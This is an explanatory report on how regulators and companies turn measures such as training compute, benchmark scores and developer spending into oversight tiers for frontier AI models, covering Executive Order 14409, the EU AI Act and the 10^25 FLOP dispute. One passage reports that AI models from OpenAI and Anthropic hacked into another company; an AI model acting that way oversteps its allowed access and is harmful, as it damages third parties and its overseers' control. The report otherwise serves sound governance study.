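# Combining several measures of AI capability into one tier of oversight

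## What an oversight tier is and how one is assigned

An oversight tier is a class of AI models, or of the companies that develop them, whose members all have the same duties. These range from filing a report with a regulator to testing a model before release, guarding it against theft, or withholding it. Governments and AI companies both use tiers, mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) cites two precedents from other industries. A US bank with $250 billion or more in assets counts as systemically important, and the Federal Reserve supervises it more closely. An online platform with 45 million monthly users in the European Union has duties that smaller platforms don't.

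Nobody can directly measure how dangerous an AI model is, so regulators use measures that they can count or score and that should rise with the danger. One is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Others are scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule; results of tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks; and the developer's size or spending. Each is a rough proxy, and they often give conflicting indications of how dangerous the same model is.

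### Why a single tier

A model's scores across areas make up its capability profile, and a tier always holds less information than the profile behind it. Most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, but a threshold (the value of a measure at which a duty begins) can impose a duty on one of two nearly identical models and not the other. This loss is worth accepting because a developer either has to hand its model to outside testers before release or it does not, and a score of 61 in cyber is not enough to determine which. Somebody must turn the profile into a yes or a no, either by applying a rule that developers can read beforehand or by deciding at the time.

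Developers have practical reasons to want the rule to be clear. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* argues that when a law's scope is unclear, cautious companies do more than it requires, while others unintentionally do too little and face penalties. The public is also harmed, through weaker protection and more litigation. In *The Frontier Scenario*, a piece of fiction from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, the law's scope is clear. A start-up that spent well over $100 million on training the year before plans a training run at four times the law's compute threshold, and its own engineers and lawyers can see that the law now covers it.

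Letting companies assign their own tier works only if outsiders can check their decisions. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide whether it applied to them, and a great many decided it did not.

Defining tiers in advance also limits the discretion of whoever applies them. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, makes this part of its definition of tiers, which specify in advance which safeguards will apply at each level of risk. Companies feel the most pressure to cut corners with their best systems, which are also the riskiest, so the week before a launch is a bad time to decide how much risk is too much. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI follows the same principle. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code choose their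 own acceptable level of risk but must set it early, so that they cannot loosen it when a release is near. This is a fairly weak constraint, since a company can still set a lax level early.

The United States tried something close to the alternative in the summer of 2026. Under *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency decides when a model becomes a "covered frontier model", with the help of a classified benchmark of cyber ability. Under a voluntary process, developers can ask the government whether a model in development qualifies, and can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes what followed. On June 12 the Commerce Department put export controls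 on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and by July 8 the administration had cleared a broad launch. Officials finished the framework in August but did not publish it. According to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), it was still unclear in mid-October which models the framework covered.

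Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the result "opaque, almost vibes-based", PYMNTS reported. Khan and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, are hardly neutral, and the government may have had good grounds for each decision. The think tank itself accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Even so, a developer planning a training run that July could not have worked out from any public text what duties it would have once the model was finished.

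### From measurement to duty

A measurement leads to a duty in five steps, illustrated here with three invented models. Each model has a score from 0 to 100 in each of four areas: biology (help with biological weapons), cyber (breaking into computer systems), autonomy (working for long stretches without human direction) and AI research (doing the work of AI developers). A model reaches a capability level when its score equals or exceeds the cut-off for that level. In this example, the cut-offs are 40 for level 1, 60 for level 2 and 80 for level 3.

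| Invented model | Training compute | Biology | Cyber | Autonomy | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (even) | 3×10^26 FLOP | 55 (level 1) | 55 (level 1) | 55 (level 1) | 55 (level 1) |
| Model B (specialist) | 8×10^24 FLOP | 20 (below 1) | 90 (level 3) | 40 (level 1) | 30 (below 1) |
| Model C (large but weak) | 2×10^26 FLOP | 30 (below 1) | 35 (below 1) | 30 (below 1) | 25 (below 1) |

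Model A is moderately good at everything. Model B is very capable in cyber but not in much else, and it took one twenty-fifth of Model C's compute to train. Model C was expensive to train, and its capabilities are disappointing. A model like B is plausible. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that some systems, such as those with certain kinds of training data, might be dangerous in one area despite poor scores on general benchmarks.

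The first step is to choose the measures. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting from the purpose of the rule. A regulator worried about misuse would look at tests of the relevant capability, while one that wants to spare start-ups would look at revenue or head count. Practical matters, above all timing, then narrow the choice. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it needs a model before it can run tests, and it doesn't know the number of users until after release. So a rule about how to handle training data cannot sensibly depend on the number of users. The choice also depends on how hard a quantity is to measure and whether anyone outside the company can verify it.

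The next step is to convert each measure into a level. Where a measure has a cut-off, the score determines the level, so Model B's 90 in cyber puts it at level 3. But a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, and that bound depends on elicitation, the effort testers make with tools, prompting or further training to draw out the model's best performance. In a scenario from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a company's own test places a model just below a cyber threshold, but government testers with better tools get it to score above the threshold.

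Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer for such borderline cases, which should be wider where measurement is poor and wider still in the higher tiers. A buffer that lowers every cut-off by just five points would raise Model A to level 2 in all four areas and Model C to level 1 in cyber, but would not change Model B's levels.

The third step is the combination rule, the formula or logical test that turns several levels and other measures into one tier. A rule that requires high compute *or* a high test score covers far more models than one that requires both. The levels in the table are therefore not enough to assign a tier to any of the three models. Some rules would place Model B, with one very high score, in a higher tier than Model A, with four middling ones, and other rules would place it lower.

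Fourth, the regulator or company attaches duties to the tier. Most are either security measures against theft of the model or deployment measures that prevent its misuse.

The last step, reassessment, should start well before release and continue after it. Caputo and colleagues would give a model a provisional tier before training begins, based on its planned compute, data and design, because protection against theft has to be in place from the start. Developers would then test the model at intervals during training, when the main training run ends, and after later refinements, which often add capability. After release, a new way around the model's safeguards, or new software that makes it more capable, can move it up a tier without any change to the model itself.

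### What the existing schemes sort

The schemes in use or proposed fall into four families. Compute thresholds assign a model to a tier by its training compute; *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP and the 10^26 threshold in a 2023 US executive order that is no longer in force. Benchmark triggers assign the tier by the model's score on a set of tests, as the classified cyber benchmark is meant to do. Company safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, define levels of dangerous capability and tie safeguards to them. Legal risk tiers are classes that a statute defines, often with several tests for entry. The families overlap, since a statute can use a compute threshold as one of its tests.

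Tier systems also differ in whether they sort models, developers or uses. The EU AI Act's best-known tiers sort uses. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) lists four: prohibited practices, high risk, limited risk and minimal risk. Employment is among the high-risk areas, so a system that ranks job applicants needs a conformity assessment, human oversight and extensive documentation before it goes on the market. The same model could face almost no requirements when used to write birthday poems. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models, and its 10^25 training-compute threshold is part of those rules. A single product can therefore fall into one tier for its model and another for its use.

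Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, prefer to sort developers rather than uses or models. Their sample text covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They argue that tiers of use apply too late to address dangers that arise in training, such as a tendency to deceive, which users can hardly detect. They also argue that tiers of models miss dangers that don't belong to any single model. A company might let a rival state steal a powerful algorithm, or fail to notice a saboteur on its staff. It might also own a skilled autonomous agent with no dangerous knowledge of biology and a weaker model that has that knowledge, and the serious risk would come from using the two together.

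Bommasani and colleagues are wary of assigning tiers by developer, at least by customary measures such as head count. Head count would leave out some leading AI companies, which are small by ordinary business standards, and might include large firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. They add that small entities, such as China's DeepSeek, can build influential and potentially risky models. A threshold on AI spending largely solves the problems with head count, but does little about small developers that build risky models. Ball and Ramakrishnan assume that frontier systems will keep costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and coming from a handful of companies. As long as that holds, their threshold covers the right developers. But if something like Model B turns out to be cheap to build, its developer could stay far below the $1 billion threshold and have no obligations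 under it.

### False alarms and misses

Any scheme will put some models in the wrong tier. A harmless model placed in a high tier is a false alarm, and a dangerous model placed in a low tier is a miss.

A false alarm does harm quickly. Safeguards cost money and limit what people can do with a model, and delay does harm too. In June, Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) described the worry that US companies could face a government speed limit while Chinese rivals, whose systems had by then caught up in cybersecurity on two separate evaluations, faced none. One venture capitalist called the prospect "hugely bearish" for investors. Holding back any model has these drawbacks, but they are needless only if the model is harmless. A false alarm also burdens the regulator, though less visibly. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that overseeing too many models draws scarce expertise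 away from the ones that most need it.

After a miss, the duties do not begin, so nobody runs the extra tests or tightens security, and the mistake may only be discovered when the model causes harm. Ball and Ramakrishnan illustrate how a compute threshold can allow this with OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024. It outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics, yet it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed that year. It is doubtful that o1-mini was dangerous enough to count as a miss, but a more dangerous model of the same size would also have fallen below the threshold.

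This kind of harm has already happened. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI had confirmed that its models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, in July, and that Anthropic then confirmed three similar cases of its own. Both developers are among the most closely watched in the world. If the tier assignment missed a model of similar ability, fewer people would be watching it.

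With the same measures, a regulator can usually reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Lower cut-offs catch more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. A safety buffer deliberately accepts more false alarms to avoid misses, which seems right where a miss could mean mass casualties. How large the buffer should be depends on what the tier requires. A dozen false alarms create little more than paperwork if the developer only has to notify a regulator, but if the tier blocks release, each one keeps a useful model from everyone who would have used it.

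## Training compute as the first filter

Most laws on frontier models start from training compute, because a developer can work it out before there is a model to test. For a dense model, which uses all of its parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on every piece of text, the estimate takes one line:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To predict a token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations for each. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was:

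6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is almost four times the EU's threshold of 10^25 and well short of the 10^26 that California, New York and Illinois use. Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens to reach 10^26. Many newer models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters on each token, and the formula should count only those active parameters.

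The other method starts from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can do 312 trillion operations a second, or 1.9×10^20 in a week. At that rate, the Llama run would occupy 20,000 chips for about ten weeks. Chips never run at full speed for that long, so this method also needs an estimate of the fraction of full speed they averaged. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on information from the developer. Companies often keep parameter and token counts secret, but a cloud provider that rents out the chips knows how many it supplied and for how long.

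### What belongs in the count

The formula covers pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, notes that there is no agreed standard for what else to include. Most estimates cover only the final pre-training run, leaving out earlier trial runs and everything done to the model afterwards. The recitals of the EU AI Act, which are explanatory notes to the law, also count the compute used for everything else meant to improve the model before release, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and generating synthetic data (training material written by other models). Under SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, a fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new model if the fine-tuning alone took more than 3×10^25 operations.

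Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, so a threshold on total compute has no empirical basis. Fine-tuning also added little to the total when they wrote, usually about 1% and rarely more than 14%. And because other companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly, someone would have to recount the total each time.

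The claim that later training adds little compute now looks wrong. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for working its way to correct answers. In an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy staff, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that compute for this training was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about a fifth as much compute on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pre-training the base model. Generating synthetic data can add as much. For Microsoft's phi-4, an extreme case, it took about a quarter as much compute as pre-training.

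These choices can move a model across a threshold. Suppose a developer spends 8×10^24 FLOP on pre-training, 1.6×10^24 on reinforcement learning and 2×10^24 on synthetic data. The narrow count, which includes only pre-training, is below the EU's threshold, but the full count of 1.16×10^25 is above it. The table gives full counts for the three invented models. Leaving out reinforcement learning now seems hard to defend. A rule can largely avoid endless recounts, which are a fair worry, by stopping the count at release, as the EU's does.

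### The case for a filter

Heim and Koessler's case for training compute is mostly practical. A developer can calculate the amount cheaply and before training begins, and cloud providers can confirm it without seeing the training data or the model's design. The case also depends on a link between compute and danger, and for this it relies on scaling laws, which are measured patterns in how a model's loss (the size of its errors in predicting text) falls as compute rises. Models with lower loss tend to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm through misuse or through failures in systems that rely on them.

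A model's loss changes more smoothly with training compute than any particular ability does. *The role of compute thresholds* gives the example of GPT-3, whose early versions scored close to zero on addition, subtraction and multiplication before performance jumped at around 2×10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and that the underlying progress is gradual. This may not matter much to a regulator, because an attack also either works or doesn't. Either way, compute is a rough guide to a model's overall capability but a poor way to predict when it will acquire a specific dangerous skill.

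For this reason, Heim and Koessler argue that crossing a compute threshold should mainly oblige a developer to notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results should then determine which safeguards the model needs. Heim and Koessler would allow some precautionary safeguards based on compute alone, provided the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary. Other measures, including tests of dangerous capabilities and "effective compute" (which adjusts training compute for better algorithms), follow risk more closely but are much harder to measure.

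Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends the same two-stage design by considering the alternative. A regulator that ignored compute and looked only at dangerous capabilities would have to require expensive tests of every new model. The tests might find a few dangerous models that a compute filter would miss, but thousands of them would be run on models that nobody has reason to worry about. This is a good argument for having some filter, but whether it should be compute depends on how well compute still predicts capability.

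### Why compute predicts capability less well than it did

The most familiar problem is that algorithms become more efficient. *The role of compute thresholds* cites research which found that better algorithms for language models were worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. If that pace held, a capability that took 10^26 operations in October 2023, when President Biden's executive order introduced that threshold, would have taken a tenth as many by the spring of 2026.

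On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. He attributed much of the recent progress to algorithms. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it isn't low because of counting only pretraining. One commenter there guesses that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, are exceptions that used more than 10^26 FLOP.

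Regulators could account for efficiency gains by lowering the threshold from time to time, but Epoch AI raises three objections that this would not resolve. First, some kinds of training add far more capability per operation than others. Second, developers spend a lot of compute that the usual count leaves out. Third, a finished product's capabilities depend on more than how its model was trained.

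Reasoning training is Epoch AI's main example of unequal returns. Epoch's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 by giving GPT-4o extra training that used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have barely changed the scores. Some of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer over each answer. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. With gains of that size, a model trained with Model B's 8×10^24 FLOP could perform like one trained with 4×10^25 to 1.6×10^26 FLOP.

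Figures from Anthropic show that pre-training loss can misrank models by capability. Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss is still useful for forecasting a model's strength straight after pre-training, but doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists some of the numbers. GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss, 0.876, and scores 137. A regulator who ranked these three models by loss would put GPT-4.5 first, ahead of the more capable o1. Compute thresholds rest on the same scaling laws, so they are open to the same error.

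Distillation is the clearest case of compute that goes uncounted. A small "student" model learns to imitate a large "teacher" and becomes much more capable than its own training would otherwise make it. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. Meta used the method for the small and medium versions of Llama 4. Epoch AI notes that current policies typically count only the student's training. This is hard to correct, because if regulators added the teacher's compute to every student, a tiny model for a phone keyboard could be assigned a count of 10^26. Reward models, which grade a model's answers during reinforcement learning, raise a similar difficulty because they can take a lot of compute to build and run, and they strongly affect what the main model learns.

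Computation spent when answering is harder still to fit into a training threshold. A model can reason at length before it replies, or attempt a problem many times and keep the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that a capability which takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses these methods. The figures are illustrative, but the direction is surely right. Ansari found no duty tied to computation at this stage in the EU AI Act, the revoked US order or Britain's emerging code of practice. Such a duty would be awkward, since a user can get a more capable system from the same model by paying for more computation. Tools can also make a model more capable without additional training. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming product, makes a Claude model a far better coder by giving it access to external tools and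 databases.

Epoch AI nevertheless does not reject compute thresholds. It expects new capabilities to keep appearing first among the developers that use the most compute. If so, a threshold can still identify the models that deserve a closer look, even if it predicts their abilities badly. McCandlish's disclosure somewhat weakens that expectation, because it shows frontier models trained with amounts of compute that the 10^26 threshold was meant to exempt.

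### How many models the lines cover

When the Biden administration chose 10^26 as its threshold, no model had reached it. The first in Epoch AI's dataset to do so was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. That June, Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These are central estimates, between a conservative and an aggressive scenario, and they cover only notable models that developers have announced and whose compute Epoch AI can estimate. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects between 103 and 306 models above the lower threshold of 10^25 by the end of 2028.

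The near-term projection may be too high. Leading companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it, and McCandlish says they have generally overestimated Anthropic's. If they have done the same for other companies, there may be fewer than 30 models above 10^26 today. But the longer trend is still upward as long as chips improve and budgets grow.

The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026, treats this growth as a defect because a threshold meant for a handful of systems is on course to cover about 200. Whether it is a defect depends on the threshold's purpose. If the aim is to watch only the few most advanced models, 200 is too many and the threshold should rise. If the law is instead meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger, the number of models doesn't matter, and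 the threshold should fall because a given capability takes less compute each year.

### The dispute over 10^25

This disagreement became political in October 2026. Anthropic had drafted a federal AI safety bill and shared it with a few congressional offices, its head of federal affairs said in a statement quoted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). *Politico* published the draft on October 16. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the bill would require outside evaluators to assess AI companies' models and practices for catastrophic risk. Hashim, like many safety advocates, thought the bill was far too weak.

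David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, thought the draft bill reached too far. It treats models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. Sacks allowed that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He criticized the threshold again on November 30. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that the leading models are near 10^27 FLOP, about a hundred times higher, so the rule would cover developers of much weaker systems. Sacks added that large companies can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones, which would give them an advantage.

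Defenders of a compute threshold usually reply that it protects small developers. The publication Transformer argued in 2024, soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, that because compute costs money, a threshold confines the duties to companies that can afford them. Heim and Koessler also count this among the advantages of using compute. The argument has some merit even at a threshold of 10^25 operations, which would take about 5,300 A100 chips ten weeks at full speed. Few start-ups use that much compute today.

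But Transformer assumed a threshold that slowly rises, so that only a handful of the largest developers ever have to comply. Anthropic wants to lower it. It backed 10^26 as a starting point when it supported California's SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for the models of large developers. A fixed threshold of 10^25 will cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper, so Sacks's word "eventually" is fair. The general case for compute thresholds therefore doesn't settle whether this one is too low.

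McCandlish's statement, four days after Sacks's remarks, weakens the claim that models near 10^25 are far from the frontier. If Anthropic can advance the frontier with less than 10^26, in some cases considerably less, then how far a model falls below 10^27 is a poor guide to how much less capable it is. McCandlish also said that a threshold of 10^26 alone would miss some capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. The claim about the incident is hard to assess, because the models involved were OpenAI's and Anthropic says it doesn't know other developers' training figures. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so it expects the lower threshold to cover more of its own models than of most other companies'. That counts against the suspicion that it chose the number to hurt competitors, but it doesn't answer Sacks's point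 about costs, because Anthropic can afford to comply and a small company might not be able to.

A threshold of 10^25 FLOP seems reasonable if developers that cross it only have to notify the regulator and run a first round of tests, because a company that can pay for a training run of that size can pay for the tests. If they have to submit their models and practices to outside evaluators, as in Anthropic's draft, the burden on a small company is much heavier. Exempting small developers would then spare them more directly than raising the compute threshold.

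### Applying the lines to the three models

Model A, at 3×10^26 FLOP, and Model C, at 2×10^26, are above both the 10^25 and 10^26 thresholds, and Model B, at 8×10^24, is below both. The choice between the two thresholds therefore does not change the result for any of these models.

The two-stage design works well for Models A and C. Their developers notify the regulator and test them, and Model A reaches level 1 in all four areas. Model C reaches level 1 in none, so its developer can drop any precautionary safeguards, and the false alarm results in an extra round of testing. Model B has the highest score in the table, 90 in cyber, but it falls below the compute threshold, so nobody has to test it. Testing corrects a filter's false alarms but not its misses, which is a reason to set the threshold low and keep the duties attached to it light.

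To catch Model B by compute alone, a regulator would need a threshold below 8×10^24 operations, which would also cover many harmless models trained with as much compute. The regulator would also have to keep lowering it. If algorithms keep improving at the rate that researchers measured for language models, another developer could train an equally capable model nine months later with 4×10^24 operations.

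## Benchmark scores as triggers

Neither compute threshold covers Model B, but a rule based on test results would, if someone runs the tests. A regulator can attach a duty to a test result in three ways. It can fix a score in advance, such as 60 on a particular cyber benchmark. It can compare each model with the best current models, so that the required score rises as they improve. Or it can combine many benchmarks into one index of general capability and set a threshold on the index.

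### Executive Order 14409 and its fixed score

The most prominent fixed trigger is American, and its score is secret. Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, as printed in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to produce a classified cyber benchmark, with a threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA director applies the threshold after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, among others. Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate". The EU also lists benchmark results among its criteria for designating models, but it sets no score.

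The other is the voluntary framework for early access, through which developers also help choose the trusted partners. The government gets up to 30 days with the model before those partners receive it, and they may receive it well before the public launch. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a draft from May had asked for at least 90 days before public release.

Designation formally invites developers to participate but does not require them to. Section 3 expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress nevertheless regards the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models ten days later as an implicit threat to any developer that declines. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could still miss dangerous models if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if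 the review is too short to find the problem.

The criteria look narrow because they cover only cyber. A model with Model B's profile, but with its score of 90 in biology rather than cyber, would not reach the threshold. In *IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order*, Rosen and O'Brien collected responses from a think tank's researchers. One of them, Theo Bearman, wanted the designation to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, as well as automated AI research. O'Brien wanted it to include models that a company never plans to release, since developers often use their strongest models internally long before the public sees them.

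### The August framework and its secrecy

The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was complete. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials went through the text with invited companies the next day, and most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on those meetings.

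Another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reports that a covered frontier model is one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. Nobody has clearly defined the last two conditions. The reported definition also mixes two kinds of trigger, since "state-of-the-art" compares a model with its rivals while the classified cyber threshold does not. If officials judge the state of the art by general ability, Model B might pass the cyber threshold easily and still fall outside the definition.

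Officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to launch as possible. The models would sit in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees would have limited access during the review. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes these employees to be the developer's own staff. If so, the framework restricts internal use for up to a month, a restriction few governance proposals have included. But because the review would come close to launch, the developer may already have been using the model for some time.

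The framework excludes open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and so leaves out the Chinese systems that most worry Washington. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes a lobbyist who said a voluntary scheme was "never going to be the right tool" for them. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reported that the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. Whatever the legal reasons for the exclusion, it is not based on measured danger. An open model that scores 90 in cyber is as capable as a closed model with the same score, and its developer cannot withdraw it after release.

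Hiding a cyber test is justified because the test loses its value once developers can train on its tasks, and because a public list of the attacks that concern the NSA would help attackers. These are weaker reasons to hide the framework, which the order doesn't classify. Sources told The Daily Signal that the framework is private for national security reasons and because it is still changing.

Keeping the framework secret mainly harms companies that were not part of the discussions, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that researchers and US allies are also left guessing. Secrecy also makes errors harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets the order as letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. De Mooy (2026), in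 *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that the administration reportedly also told the government's own AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments. Semafor reported that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued in September for disclosure of the framework and the legal authority behind it.

Even the purpose of the threshold has become less clear. In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Taken literally, that would leave the threshold with little function.

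De Mooy's remedy comes from export controls. For decades the US government published the encryption key lengths and chip speeds at which its controls applied, while keeping its methods of assessment classified. The comparison is helpful but imperfect, because anyone can count the bits in a key, whereas a published threshold of 60 would mean nothing to a developer that has never seen the test. The published threshold would have to use something a developer can measure alone, such as training compute or a score on an open cyber benchmark, and a model that reached it would then take the secret test. De Mooy proposes a public screen of this kind, which would reveal very little about the secret test. The Federation of American Scientists would deal with errors separately, by using research centres that already do classified work, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors.

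### Keeping pace with the best models

A fixed score gets easier to reach every year, but a relative definition avoids this because its threshold rises as models improve. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a relative definition to decide which companies can join. Its *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months", on either conventional benchmarks or assessments of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, instead includes any general-purpose model or system "no more than a year behind" the state of the art on a broad set of general benchmarks.

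The auditing paper treats the two definitions as similar, the main difference being that its own covers whole systems, including the software around a model. The definitions also differ on specialized models. The Forum accepts high-risk capability assessments as an alternative to general benchmarks, so Model B could qualify if its 90 in cyber beat the score of every model that had been in wide use for a year. The auditing definition would exclude Model B because of its poor general results. The auditing paper acknowledges this gap and suggests adding separate thresholds for particular dangers.

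If the best model scores 90 on a broad set of tests and the best scores have been rising by 12 points a year, a model needs about 78 to count as frontier under either definition. If progress slows to 2 points a year, the requirement soon rises to 88. A rival at 85 then no longer counts as frontier, although its capability hasn't changed. *Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope and that faster progress would bring in more.

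If progress stopped altogether, the two definitions would cover different sets of models. After a year, the leading model would itself be a year old, and newer models could match it but not outperform it. On a single overall score, the Forum's definition would then cover at most one model, or none if two old models were tied at the top. The auditing definition would cover every model that had caught up with the leader, since all of them would be zero years behind. So the paper's prediction that very few systems would be covered holds for the start of a slowdown, but not for a long one in which competitors keep improving.

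There is a reasonable case for watching the newest models most closely, because people understand them least. But a relative trigger releases a model from its duties when rivals improve, even though the model still has the capabilities that made it worrying. It is also hard to plan around, since a developer's status depends on what other companies release. *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that compute, revenue and spending are more predictable, but prefers performance because it is more closely related to the risk. A relative definition seems well suited to deciding whom to audit or invite to a meeting, but less suited to duties that respond to a specific danger, because those duties can lapse while the danger remains.

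### One score from many benchmarks

Both relative definitions need a way to say which model is better overall, and models rarely take the same tests. Psychologists met this problem with pupils who sat different exams, and developed item response theory to solve it. The theory gives each test-taker an ability and each question a difficulty, and links them with a logistic curve:

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

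Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the probability of a correct answer is one half. The probability approaches 1 as ability rises above difficulty and 0 as ability falls below it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI launched in October 2025, applies this curve to AI models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. It treats each benchmark as a single question and uses the curve to predict a model's score on it. The method starts with guesses for every θ, a and b, then adjusts them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. A model can then get an ability score from whichever benchmarks it has been tested on, if enough other models link those benchmarks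 to the rest.

The scale is arbitrary, because adding ten points to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, the curve predicts a score of about 27% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73% for GPT-5.

Such an index lets a regulator add new and harder tests without restarting the scale, and express "a year behind" in points. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best score had been rising by about 15 points a year since the spring of 2024, so a model a year behind would have been about 15 points below the leader. Kaplan's 2026 post for Anthropic also ranked models on an index of general capability.

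The drawback is that each time somebody adds a benchmark or a batch of models, the fitting slightly changes every model's ability score. An unchanged model could cross a legal threshold of 145 because of a routine update to the index. A law that used an index would have to specify which version applies and who may revise it.

### How much a single factor explains

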